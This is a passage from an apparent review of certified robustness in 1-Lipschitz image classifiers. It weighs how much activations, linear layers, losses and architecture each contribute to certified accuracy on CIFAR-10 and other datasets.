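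Lai and colleagues also replace the loss, arguing that certificate regularisation has a discontinuous gradient that can dominate training. A two-class example with γ = 0.5 shows both effects. Near a margin of zero, cross-entropy falls at a rate of 0.50 as the margin grows. The regulariser adds nothing to this rate just below zero and 0.35 just above it. At a margin of 2, cross-entropy contributes only 0.12 but the regulariser still contributes 0.35, so it supplies three quarters of the gradient even though the margin is already big.

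Their alternative, the logit annealing loss, aims to enlarge the margins of most images instead of concentrating on a few, because a 1-Lipschitz network has limited capacity. They measure capacity by Rademacher complexity, which describes how well a class of functions can match random labels of 1 and −1. They prove a lower bound on the margin loss that rises as this complexity falls, so a network with little capacity cannot give every image a large margin.

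Lai and colleagues report that BRONet outperformed earlier methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet. The result combines the effects of a new linear layer, a new architecture and a new loss, so it is little evidence of how much the activation adds.

### The activation's share of recent progress

Trained without generated images, LipNeXt certifies 73.2% of CIFAR-10 test images at 36/255, about ten points more than the best network of Singla and colleagues. Its activation is β-Abs, a variant of the absolute value. Under a spectral norm bound, absolute-value and MaxMin networks can represent the same functions on bounded inputs, so the choice between them is unlikely to account for the ten points. LipNeXt also has 256 million parameters, different linear layers and a different way of updating those layers during training.

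The table compares how several changes affect certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255. All the rows on linear layers and architecture use MaxMin.

| Change | Gain in points | Source |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMin to N-activation | −0.1 to 0.8 | Prach and Lampert |
| MaxMin to Householder, 5 to 20 layers | −0.1 to 0.9 | Singla and colleagues |
| MaxMin to Householder, best depth for each | 0.05 | Singla and colleagues |
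| Certificate regularisation | 0.25 to 1.05 | Singla and colleagues |
| Almost-orthogonal to skew orthogonal layers | 1.7 | Prach and Lampert |
| Block to skew orthogonal convolution, best depth for each | 3.4 | Singla and colleagues |
| Spectral normalization to block convolution | 4.6 | Li and colleagues |
| Dense to convolutional network | 8.3 | Li and colleagues |
| Generated images and twice the parameters | 8.5 | Hu and colleagues |

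These gains are measured from different starting points, so they can't be added together, but they differ enough to allow a rough comparison. Once a network uses MaxMin, switching to another gradient-preserving activation usually changes certified accuracy by less than a point, while better linear layers can add several points.

Some of the larger figures also need qualification, because Singla and colleagues trained all their networks with the same initial learning rate of 0.1, which may not suit the block convolution. Prach and Lampert chose a separate rate for each type of layer, and the three types differed by only 1.7 points on CIFAR-10 with MaxMin. The ranking of the layers also depended on the dataset. On Tiny-ImageNet, certified accuracy was 3.6 points lower with skew orthogonal layers than with almost-orthogonal ones.

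The dense network of Li and colleagues had 5.3 million parameters, more than twice as many as the convolutional network that beat it, so the gain from convolutions does not come from a larger network.

Hu and colleagues changed the training data and the network size together in their last step, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the 8.5 points. Size alone does not help at every radius, since enlarging LipNeXt without generated images lowered its certified accuracy at 108/255.

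How much the loss matters depends on the radius. At 36/255, certificate regularisation adds about as much certified accuracy as a change of activation. At 108/255, it adds 4.3 to 5.1 points on CIFAR-10, while the N-activation adds at most 0.7.
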